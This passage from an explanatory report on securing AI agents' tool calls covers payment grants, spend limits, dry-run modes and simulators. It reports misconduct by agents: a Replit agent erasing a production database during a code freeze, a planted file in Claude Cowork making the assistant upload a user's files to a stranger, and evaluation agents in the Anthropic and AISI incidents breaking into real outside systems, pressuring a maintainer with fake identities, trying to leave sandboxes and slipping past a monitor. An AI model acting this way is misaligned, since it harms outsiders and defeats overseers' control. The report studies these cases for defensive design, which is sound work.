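4. The assistant pays £420 to the account in the supplier records, with the invoice number as the reference.

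A forged invoice could produce a false "yes", but it couldn't supply another account number. The payee and the decision to pay would come from a trusted context, while the payment reference could contain untrusted text. Costa and colleagues apply the same rule to messages, requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the body.

Labels that list permitted readers are combined by intersection. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read the supplier list and Ben, Carol and Dan may read the payroll, only Ben and Carol may receive a summary that draws on both. Fides can enforce this for data that the agent copies or summarises, but it doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent pays suppliers early only when the firm's bank balance is high, a supplier who is paid early can infer that the balance is high.

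CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the work more strictly. According to Li and colleagues, one model turns the user's request into a program that fixes the steps and how data passes between them, and a second model, which takes no part in the planning, processes the untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where every value came from and who may read it. This requires repeatedly writing code and running it under restrictions. On 200 benchmark instances, Li and colleagues measured average times of 6.3 seconds with no protection, 10.3 seconds with their own ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL.

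Exact matching can also cause provenance checks to refuse legitimate tasks. Ameur and colleagues built a simplified check modelled on CaMeL's, and it stopped all 50 of their wrong-value cases. It also refused 16 of 50 legitimate tasks because the user had named a person or a web service by a familiar name instead of the exact address. They warn against using simplified checks like this one to rank the original systems.

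For a payment with one sensitive argument, AgentCap's check is probably enough, and it can be added to an existing agent. Full tracking is easier to justify for an assistant that reads confidential files and writes messages, because the risk is in what the model does with a whole document.

### Forbidden combinations

An easier way to prevent leaks is to stop any one run from holding two permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading confidential records and sending messages outside the firm. AgentCap does this with exclusion groups, which it checks against the permissions a session already holds. In a small controlled test of this mechanism alone, it refused both forbidden combinations that the researchers tried.

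AgentCap turns a rule about three groups into rules about every pair, which can be stricter than the firm wants. The firm might object only to an assistant that reads confidential records, reads outside mail and sends messages, and accept one that does any two of these. But if a rule names all three, AgentCap would stop the assistant from reading an emailed invoice and then looking up the supplier in a confidential file.

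Token expiry could also let an agent get around a forbidden pair. When checking prerequisites, AgentCap counts a permission as held only while its token is valid. If the same applies to forbidden pairs, an agent could read the confidential records, wait 30 seconds for the token to expire and then ask for permission to send a message, with the records still in the model's context. Fides avoids this because its labels stay with the data. A firm using forbidden combinations should count every permission the session has held, including expired ones.

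### What a rate limit can and cannot do

A limit on each call does not limit the total. Under a limit of £100 per payment, the assistant can still send £1,000 by making ten payments of £100. With a cumulative limit of £420, the first four payments go through and the fifth fails, because it would bring the total to £500. If a grant allows n payments of at most m each and T in total, the largest possible loss is the smaller of n × m and T.

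A rate limit caps the number of calls in a period, such as one payment a minute. At £100 each, that still allows £6,000 in an hour. The limit slows the loss and gives somebody time to notice, but the loss can keep growing until the permission expires or someone withdraws it.

Rate limits and expiry also apply equally to genuine and malicious calls. In another of AgentCap's controlled scenarios, an attacker tried to add three calls to a legitimate workflow. An agent with standing authority made all three. A version with only an expiry time and a call budget allowed eight calls before the budget ran out. AgentCap's full set of checks blocked the three malicious calls and let the workflow finish. A budget can even help an attacker disrupt a workflow. If only one payment is permitted and a malicious call uses it, the genuine invoice goes unpaid.

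Rate limits are more useful for searches and other reads. ToolFence exempts reads from its budgets, which is convenient when an agent has to look through several files to find the right one, but an agent with unlimited reads can copy an entire mailbox. A cap on searches would also limit how much an agent could learn about a hidden field by filtering repeatedly, the leak that Millstone and colleagues found.

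### Two payments at the same moment

Even a cumulative limit can fail if two calls arrive together. Suppose two copies of the assistant each try to pay £420 from a budget of £420. If the second checks the balance before the first has recorded its payment, both find £420 available and both pay, so the firm sends £840.

Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, sets out a remedy in an individual draft submitted to the IETF. The grant is a signed document that states the limit, and a shared database keeps the count. The database computes:

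remaining = total − consumed − reserved

A call must reserve its amount before it can act. The database checks the remaining balance and reserves the amount in one indivisible step, so no other call can read the balance in between.

| Event | Consumed | Reserved | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £0 | £0 | £420 |
| First call reserves £420 | £0 | £420 | £0 |
| Second call asks for £420 and fails | £0 | £420 | £0 |
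| First call is about to go to the bank | £420 | £0 | £0 |
| Bank confirms, and the first call commits | £420 | £0 | £0 |

Just before the request goes to the bank, the database confirms that the reservation hasn't passed its deadline and that nobody has revoked the grant. It then moves the £420 from reserved to consumed. The commit afterwards records the outcome without charging the £420 again. If the program crashes before sending the request, the deadline passes with no record of the request going out, so the database can treat the payment as never sent and release the £420.

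Every program that can use the grant must share this database. If two servers each kept a separate count, each would allow £420, and comparing logs at the end of the day would reveal the overspend only after it had happened. If a firm can't share a database between servers, Schrock's draft requires it to restrict the grant to one server or describe the limit as applying to each server separately.

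The same accounting closes a gap in AgentCap's rules for passing on a grant, which let the assistant and the payments agent make one payment each. Under Schrock's rules, any amount passed on comes out of the giver's budget. If the assistant gives the payments agent £420, the database deducts that sum from the assistant's balance before registering the new grant, leaving the assistant with nothing to spend.

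The draft also guards against confusion between pounds and pence. It writes amounts as whole numbers with a currency and a number of decimal places, so £420.00 is written as 42,000, with sterling as the currency and two decimal places. The database refuses a request whose currency or decimal places differ from the grant's. As in Silverlock's design, the program checks and sends the same frozen request, so it can't reserve £420 and then send £42,000.

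### Retries that must not pay twice

When a confirmation is lost, the assistant cannot tell whether the bank paid. Schrock's draft gives each attempted operation an identifier, and the database rejects any identifier it has already recorded under that grant, whatever the outcome of the first attempt. A program that receives no reply must look up the original operation instead of starting another.

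If the firm can prove that the request never left for the bank, the database returns the £420 to the budget but keeps the old identifier blocked. If the request did leave and nobody can establish the result, the £420 still counts as spent. ToolFence similarly holds the reserved use until somebody establishes what happened. An invoice may go unpaid for a day as a result.

These rules work only if a retry carries the same identifier. If the model makes up a new one for each attempt, a retry would become a new payment. A budget of £420 would still block the second payment, but a budget of £5,000 for a batch of invoices could let it through. Ordinary code should therefore build the identifier from the supplier, the invoice number and an attempt number that goes up only after the database has confirmed that the previous attempt was never sent. Without the attempt number, one failed connection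 would permanently block the invoice.

### Allowed internet addresses

Limits on amounts and payees depend on the firm knowing what a call does. A list of permitted internet addresses gives much less information about this, because one address can accept many kinds of request. If the bank's site takes payments, registers new payees and provides statements, a rule that permits its address permits all three.

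Anthropic found this out with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine could connect only to approved addresses, including that of Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. That service also stores uploaded files for any customer who presents a valid key. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and somebody else's key, and Claude uploaded the user's files to that person's account. The program that checked connections worked correctly and allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

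Anthropic now suggests thinking of an allowlist as a "capability grant", because approving an address approves every function that someone can reach through it. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. The broader access also weakens rules against combining capabilities. For example, a firm may forbid a run from both reading confidential records and sending messages, but overlook that an approved address accepts uploads.

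The fix is a program inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so a key planted in a file no longer works. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. For the bank, the firm would need a similar program that allows only payment requests made with the firm's own credentials. A request to register a new payee would then fail even if it went to an approved address.

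## Dry runs, simulated tools and real actions

A run's execution mode determines whether the same £420 payment request goes to the bank or to a test copy of the bank's service, which moves no money. A firm trying out its assistant or a new policy has to be sure which one the request will reach. The mode is easy to get wrong, partly because product documentation uses "dry run" in two senses.

### Two meanings of "dry run"

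In the usual sense, a dry run computes and shows what an action would do without doing it. Hedera, a public ledger network, uses the term this way in its documentation page *Dry Run & Policy Integrity Tests*, which describes users simulating a workflow without changing the live environment.

Google Cloud uses the term "dry run" for a log-only policy. When DRY_RUN is on for its semantic governance policies, the judging model still assesses each tool call and logs a verdict, but every call goes ahead. The documentation describes this as "an audit-only or simulation mode", although only the blocking is simulated. AI Agent Assembly, another project for governing agents, similarly lists the verdicts from its log-only mode under an option named "dry-run-only".

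Suppose someone at the firm switches on DRY_RUN, believing that the assistant can now only rehearse, and asks it to pay the £420 invoice. The model mixes up pounds and pence. The policy engine logs a denial but doesn't block the payment, so the bank pays £42,000. Anyone who reads the log the next morning may conclude that the policy stopped the payment. *ToolContractGate* (2026), which checks each call against an approved description of the tool, avoids this confusion. In its log-only mode, it keeps both the decision that the checks produced and the decision that took effect, which is always "allow".

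Whether a policy is enforced and whether the tools are real are separate settings, as the £42,000 call shows.

| | Simulated bank | Real bank |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced policy | Refused | Refused |
| Log-only policy | Simulated payment, with a denial in the log | £42,000 paid, with a denial in the log |

A log-only policy is still useful. The Google engineer quoted by Help Net Security recommends reviewing the judge's verdicts in log-only mode before enforcing them. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* suggests compiling a report of everything that "would have been blocked". AI Agent Assembly proposes an automatic test that runs an agent under a changed policy and rejects the change if the log shows that any action would have been denied.

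The safest place for such a policy is the bottom left of the table. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on the safety of agents' tool calls. Its observe mode recorded forbidden calls without stopping them, and all the tools were mock-ups. A firm that has to try a new policy on live runs should keep enforcing its existing fixed rules at the same time.

### Previews, simulators and copies

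There are four common ways to see what an agent would do without letting it do it.

| Method | What happens to the £420 payment | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own preview | The payment tool checks the request and shows the transfer it would make | Problems that arise only during execution, such as a lost confirmation |
| A tool imitated by a language model | A model writes a plausible reply from the bank | Whether the bank would reply that way |
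| A coded simulator | A program reduces an invented balance and replies | Behaviour of the real tool that nobody recorded |
| A copy with separate credentials | A test version of the bank's service moves money between test accounts | Problems in the live data, and how outsiders would respond |

Engineers who manage computer systems have used previews for years. Terraform, a program that sets up cloud services from a written description, has a "plan" command that compares the description with what exists and lists what it would create, change or destroy. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, offers a server-side dry run, in which the server runs its normal checks on a request but doesn't save the result. Both previews use the current state of the real system, which the other methods can only approximate. But a plan can look correct and still fail, for instance if the cloud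 provider refuses a request for more machines. An independent project, mcp4h, applies the idea to MCP by adding a preview flag to its file-editing tool.

Many tools have no preview, but a language model can imitate almost any of them. ToolEmu did this in 2023, and *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) mentions it as a system that exposed consequential failures in high-stakes tools. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two models trained on more than 10 million records of agents at work to imitate seven kinds of environment, including MCP tools, command lines and Android phones. Each model predicts what the agent would see next from a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action.

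Such a simulator is useful partly because real actions may be irreversible, and partly because it can produce faults on demand. In one example, the simulator follows instructions to let a software download finish and then report a full disk during installation. The firm could similarly specify that a payment succeeds but its confirmation gets lost, which few banks would arrange for a customer, and then see whether the assistant pays twice.

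An imitated reply can be convincing but wrong. OpenAI has published good evidence that inaccurate environments can hide bad behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply and counted misbehaviour. They then compared these counts with the model's behaviour after release.

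The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for something other than doing the task properly. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The environment errors include faults in how the team generated replies as well as poorly reproduced tools, and the conversations were ordinary chats rather than payments. Even so, a clean set of simulated runs doesn't prove that a mistake is rare.

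### How closely a coded simulator matches the real tool

A coded simulator gives more consistent answers because an ordinary program produces them. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built simulators of personal applications such as Slack and Instagram to test agents without using anybody's own account. They first connected the real tools to test accounts. People wrote valid calls for each tool, and a language model made invalid versions, for example by leaving out a required value. The researchers sent both kinds to the live services and recorded the replies. A language model then wrote a Python program for each tool that reproduced the recorded behaviour and kept track of changes, so an agent that created a calendar event could find it later.

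To measure accuracy, they replayed 50 recorded calls to Lark, a workplace application. They also tried a simulator based only on Lark's documentation.

| Basis of the simulator | Real successes that it reproduced | Real failures that it reproduced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

The documentation-based simulator often refused valid calls because it applied restrictions that Lark doesn't have. The recorded calls made a large difference, but the test covered one application, and with 50 calls the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. Wang and colleagues also restored the exact data that Lark held before each call, so the test left out errors caused by outdated data. If each call had an independent 94% chance of matching, all the calls in a ten-call run would match only 54% of the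 time.

A simulated tool can also succeed and fail in the same cases as the real one but interpret the same input differently. If the simulated payment tool took pence and the real one took pounds, a developer who adjusted the assistant until it passed every test would have taught it to enter 42,000 for a £420 payment. In its first live payment, the assistant would try to pay £42,000. The grant's £420 limit would stop this, which is a good reason to enforce the same grant in tests and watch for differences when the first live run begins.

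A separate copy of the real system avoids most of these errors because it runs the same software. The firm has to keep the copy up to date and decide what data to put in it. Using real supplier records makes the tests more realistic but exposes those records to another system. The copy also needs its own keys. Wang and colleagues needed test accounts before they could record anything, so building a simulator doesn't remove the need for separate credentials.

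### Agents make poor use of simulated results

Some researchers let the agent itself use the simulator. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a web agent that requests a prediction of the next page before it clicks "Purchase", and changes its plan if the predicted page shows an unexpected charge. In *Gecko* (2026), a model tries a sequence of tool calls in a simulated environment and learns from the failures before it uses the real tools.

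Agents may benefit less than hoped from trying actions in simulation. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that accept images and text. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake on a grid, navigating through rooms, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles. At each step, the model could act for real or try the action in an exact copy of the environment, so the simulator's predictions were accurate. The table shows five of the models.

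| Model | Cases in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator, one did the same, and only the two GPT-5 models improved. When Qian and colleagues forced the models to simulate before acting, average success fell on every type of task. Heavier simulator use correlated with lower success, though models probably also simulate more when a task is going badly. The models often replanned repeatedly without making progress. They also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several.

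All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tasks involved office tools, so newer models may do better with a payment preview. For now, the firm shouldn't rely on the assistant to notice that a preview shows £42,000. Ordinary code can compare the previewed payee and amount with the grant instead.

The experiment also let the model choose, for each action, whether to take it in the copy or for real. This was harmless in a puzzle, but if the model had access to a bank account, a planted instruction could make it send a real payment when it was only meant to simulate one.

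### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, erased a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* retell the case. SaaStr, a company that serves software businesses, was on day nine of an eleven-day project. Despite repeated instructions about the freeze, the agent ran a command that changed the structure of the production database and wiped records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then admitted that it had "destroyed months of your work in seconds" and said that nobody could reverse the deletion, but restoring the data worked.

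According to UT Austin, the freeze existed only as words that the model could ignore, and a single credential gave access to both the development and production databases. Nobody saw the exact command before it ran, and the agent's account was the only record of what it had done. The slides are second-hand, so this diagnosis deserves more caution than the outline of events. If it is right, the command had the same access during the freeze as before it, so the agent didn't need to get around any control.

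With separate credentials, the same command would have run on a development database, where the loss would have been minor. Separate credentials would not have helped if the agent had been doing authorised work on the production database. In that case, the platform would have needed a rule enforced outside the model to block destructive commands during a freeze.

### Fixing the execution mode in the grant

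The remedy is to state the mode, simulated or real, in the grant. The issuer sets it when the run starts, and the enforcement point uses it to choose where to send each call and which key to attach. The model can't change the mode, and switching from simulated to real actions requires a new grant.

None of the thirteen fields in *AgentCap*'s token holds an execution mode, and neither do the minimum fields that *Insuring Every Action* (2026) lists for its signed tokens. Other formats have fields where an issuer could add one. The tokens in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) include constraints on the access they grant, and Raut's transaction tokens have an optional field for an agent's operational constraints. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), an IETF draft for agents, provides for operational constraints and the context of the task.

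Several systems make the mode a setting of the software that runs the agent. *Agentao* (2026) describes a "plan" mode that allows safe inspection but refuses to write files. Settings like this need rules for what happens when a session resumes or starts other agents, and the rules can be hard to follow. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, explains that resuming a session from the terminal restores plan mode but not the mode that bypasses permission checks. If a parent agent runs without these checks, so do its child agents, whatever their own settings. The handbook also corrects its first version's description of the mode of some child agents.

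The following illustrative design, which is not a published format, adds a signed mode field to AgentCap's token. The staff member chooses a simulated or live run at the start, and the policy engine copies that choice into every token for the run. When the assistant calls send_money, the enforcement point reads the mode from the token and looks up the settings in a table that the agent can't edit.

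| | Simulated run | Live run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name that the model sees | send_money | send_money |
| Address | The bank's test service | The bank's payment service |
| Key | Valid only for test accounts | Valid for paying suppliers |
| Supplier records | A copy with test account numbers | The firm's own records |
| Network | Live addresses blocked | Test addresses blocked |

If the token has no mode, the enforcement point refuses the call. It also ignores any mode stated in the call's arguments, because the model wrote them.

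The separate keys matter most because if somebody mistypes an address and a simulated payment goes to the real bank, the bank will reject the test key. Money can move by mistake only if both the address and the key are wrong, and the network block is a third safeguard. The firm should therefore avoid storing both keys in one file where a single error could swap them.

Existing systems already have some of the parts needed to separate simulated from real actions. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) can fetch the credentials for a call only after authorising it, and it never trusts the agent software's claim about which user is active. A gateway should also not trust the agent software's claim about whether a run is simulated or real. The gateway in *KedgeFlow* (2026) checks signed grants and then sends each call to a fixed mock target. The paper leaves connections to production systems for future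 work, so its tests show that a gateway can handle signed grants with no real system behind it, but not that it can keep simulated and real systems separate.

The model doesn't need to know whether a run is simulated or real. Williams and colleagues point out that models sometimes infer that they are in a test and behave differently, so the firm will learn more if the tools look the same in both modes. This also means safety can't depend on telling the model that nothing is real. The label in the token will be wrong if the table behind it is wrong. In the 2026 evaluation incidents, for example, systems labelled as simulated turned out to be real.

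Passing on a grant needs one more condition besides AgentCap's five. If m is the mode of the assistant's token and m′ the mode of the new one, then

m′ = m

A simulated run must not create a live token. A live run should not create a simulated token either, so rehearsals should have their own runs. Although a simulated token would reduce what the second agent can do, that agent could report a payment that never happened, and the assistant might then record the invoice as paid.

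When the rehearsal is satisfactory, the firm lets the simulated grant expire and, after any approval it requires, issues a live one. For a single invoice, the live step may not need a model at all. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, has a mode in which the agent can only prepare a draft. If the agent tries to submit it, the software rejects and records the attempt. Once the customer has confirmed the details, the software submits the draft itself, but only if the specified fields match what the customer confirmed. The firm could handle the £420 payment in the same way, so that a planted instruction would have no effect after the confirmation.

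### Four failures to plan for

Reading from live systems makes a simulated run a better test because it uses real data, such as invoices, but it can also change those systems. For example, opening an emailed invoice may mark it as read, and a colleague who pays only the unread ones would then miss it. Labels on tools don't reliably show which ones are safe. According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), a tool can carry a hint that it only reads, but a server could set that hint and delete files anyway. Software is supposed to treat such hints as unreliable unless the server is trusted, and to treat unlabelled tools as potentially destructive. Agentao's read-only mode relies on a flag of this kind.

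The design above avoids the problem by sending reads to the test systems too. If the firm wants to use real invoices, it can export copies before the run, or use a key that the mail server limits to operations that change nothing. The same blog distinguishes a hint, which can inform a decision, from a guarantee, which has to come from the authorisation layer or the software that runs the tools.

The mcp4h preview flag is sent in a part of the MCP call reserved for additional information. A payment tool whose developer didn't know about the flag would probably ignore it and make the payment. Kubernetes guards against a similar problem by rejecting a dry-run request that would trigger an outside extension unless the extension's developer has declared it safe for dry runs.

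In a simulated run, a tool that ignores the dry-run flag would only move test money. Before relying on a tool's previews, the firm can therefore request one on the test service and confirm that the balance hasn't changed. A preview that needs live data should use a key that can't make payments, so that any payment the tool attempts will fail.

**The system can change between preview and execution.** The assistant rehearses the payment at two o'clock, and at ten past a colleague pays the same invoice by hand. The preview was correct, but carrying it out now would pay the supplier twice. Rehearsing and paying in separate runs makes this more likely, because more time passes between the two.

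The usual answer is to record the facts behind a decision and check them again just before acting. In UT Austin's example, an agent prepares to publish a make-up quiz, provided that nobody has attempted it and it isn't already public. If either fact has changed, the software stops and prepares a new request. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) likewise recommends that approvals cover a specific target and change, and that software check their conditions again before execution. In *Insuring Every Action*, the token contains a fingerprint of the data the agent read and can't be used for the original action if that data has changed.

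For the invoice, it is enough to check that it is still unpaid, that the supplier isn't on hold and that the account number hasn't changed. If the fingerprint also covered the firm's bank balance, almost any other transaction would block the payment. A change could still occur in the instant between the check and the payment. *Cordon* (2026) reduces this risk in longer tasks by holding back a task's effects until a single point just before they become irreversible, but no check on the firm's side can stop a colleague from paying through the bank's website at that moment. Only the bank can prevent the duplicate, for example by refusing a second payment with the same invoice number.

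If the assistant goes live with a simulated run still in its context, it may send a remittance note to an invented address or pay an invented account number, and either could belong to a stranger. Good simulators produce values that look real. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), which uses a small language model to imitate tools, instructs the model to avoid obvious placeholders like "user@example.com" and write realistic values such as "sarah.chen@techcorp.com". This makes for better practice, but it removes the signs that a value is fictitious.

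This could easily happen in Qian and colleagues' setup, which stored real and simulated results in the same history. The live run should therefore start with an empty context and take the payee and the amount from the firm's records or from a person. It can reuse the procedure from the rehearsal, such as checking for a hold before paying, but none of the values. If some notes have to carry over, the policy's author can label everything from a simulator as untrusted, and AgentCap's check on sources will then refuse an account number that came only from a simulator. The firm can also give its test suppliers account numbers that the bank would reject, so that a leaked number causes an error instead of a payment.

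## The 2026 evaluation incidents, in which the label "simulation" was false

A simulated run is safe only if it can't reach anything real. In four cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Claude models, the prompt said the model had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet.

The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards that stop its released products from carrying out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the incidents, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds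 a fourth.

### What the prompts authorised

A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. No prompt specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. The models had permission to attack a fictional target, and the evaluators relied on a closed network to protect everybody else.

| Model | Runs | What led it outside the exercise | Effect on outsiders |
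|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | It downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It treated a public software registry as part of the exercise | 15 outside systems ran its harmful code, and it entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Its target shut down after 24 hours, so it looked elsewhere | It broke into one outside system |
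| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and couldn't end the task | It broke into an outside machine and read one person's personal information |

Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software broke the command for ending the task.

Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching 141,006 runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The connection was already open for the Claude models, so they didn't have to break out. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

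### How Anthropic changed its explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The models had been told they had no internet access, and these exercises often include realistic details, so a model could reasonably mistake a real website for part of the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it had identified by then, stopped on its own when it recognised a real company.

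By 9 September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm).

One experiment supports the finding of bias particularly well, because it shows that Mythos 5 could recognise a real system but rarely did so while pursuing the flag. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

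Anthropic also ran resampling experiments, in which researchers restart a model partway through a transcript, change some of the text and see what the model does next.

| Model | Text added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that a system was real | It said the system might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went outside the exercise in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
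| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope, just before its next action | It stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted on the real site in 67%, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | It acted in 23%, almost always only reading |
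| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | It never acted |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but acted as if it had permission. More evidence that the company was real therefore did not change its behaviour, but telling it that it lacked permission did. Mythos 5 followed the reminder far less often after three more turns of its own work, whereas an enforcement point would apply the same limit to every call.

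The experiments also weakened the encouraging sign from July. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. But when its instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A working way to end the task might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents, since the early Opus 4.6 was also trying to exit.

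These replays are limited because they start from a transcript that may already contain harmful actions, which could encourage the model to continue, and because language models graded most of the results. Anthropic therefore built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the stated scope, and ran models through it from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

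Anthropic warns against treating these percentages as rates for ordinary use. The program that simulates the environment is designed to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often deployed models face impossible tasks with unclear permissions. The newer models took severe actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. The difference between Mythos 5 and the newer models is better evidence than any single rate.

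The behaviour also occurred outside cybersecurity. In ordinary coding tasks that a model couldn't finish inside its sandbox (the closed environment it worked in), Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Mythos 5's reasoning also led one of Anthropic's offline monitors to treat the setting as simulated, so that monitor would probably have missed the incident.

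The operational explanation is still partly right, because Anthropic says the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Evaluators can close the connection without determining what the models believed.

Anthropic was investigating its own models, so an outside review would be more credible. The company signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish assessments of incidents without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

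METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by late November 2026, although it has published two other pieces about Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that risk report. The other piece, a November report, examines how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the incident investigation.

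### When internet access was deliberate

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

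In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI shut everything down within about an hour.

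AISI hadn't told the agents to keep away from outside people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI's run needed both a simulated target network and real downloads, so a switch between simulated and real actions would not have solved the problem. Setting it to "simulated" would have blocked the downloads, and setting it to "real" would have allowed the agent to contact strangers.

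A list of permitted targets might have helped if it had covered the simulated network and a few download sites. But GitHub, where programmers publish tools, is also where the agent created accounts and submitted its code. As with Claude Cowork's allowlist, approving the site's address would have allowed everything the agent did there. AISI would have needed a program that allowed downloads from GitHub but refused sign-ups, messages and uploads. Alternatively, it could have copied the tools into the test network beforehand, although an agent might then have lacked a tool that nobody had expected it to need.

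The software developer Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted these agents' network access, and found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had also turned off the model developers' safeguards. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

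### What a per-run grant would have changed

If each of Anthropic's runs had carried a signed grant with its execution mode set to "simulated", the issuer would have relied on the same configuration that everybody wrongly believed. The signature would still have been valid, because a signature proves who made a statement, not whether it is true. A policy service that allowed any attack in a simulated run would therefore have allowed attacks on real companies.

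A firewall that allows traffic only to the machines in the exercise would have blocked those connections, whatever mode the grant specified. It would have had to cover every machine in the exercise, not just the one the agent ran on, because the research model and the early Opus 4.6 both reached the internet through other machines.

A firewall can also be misconfigured, and if the policy service relies on the firewall working, one mistake makes both checks fail. The two checks need separate sources of information. The evaluator could list the permitted machines in the grant and have the policy service refuse everything else, even when the network is supposed to be closed. An open connection would have been harmless as long as every request passed through the enforcement point. Agents in these exercises can run their own commands, so that point has to be on the network, where it can check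 the destination of each connection.

Such a list has to identify machines precisely. Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real website, so a list that permitted the target by name might have let Opus 4.7 attack the real company. A list of the IP addresses of the machines in the exercise would have been safer.

Writing a list of targets would also have defined the scope, which none of the prompts did, perhaps because a closed network made it seem unnecessary. A grant with no targets permits nothing, so somebody would have had to decide the scope before the run could begin.

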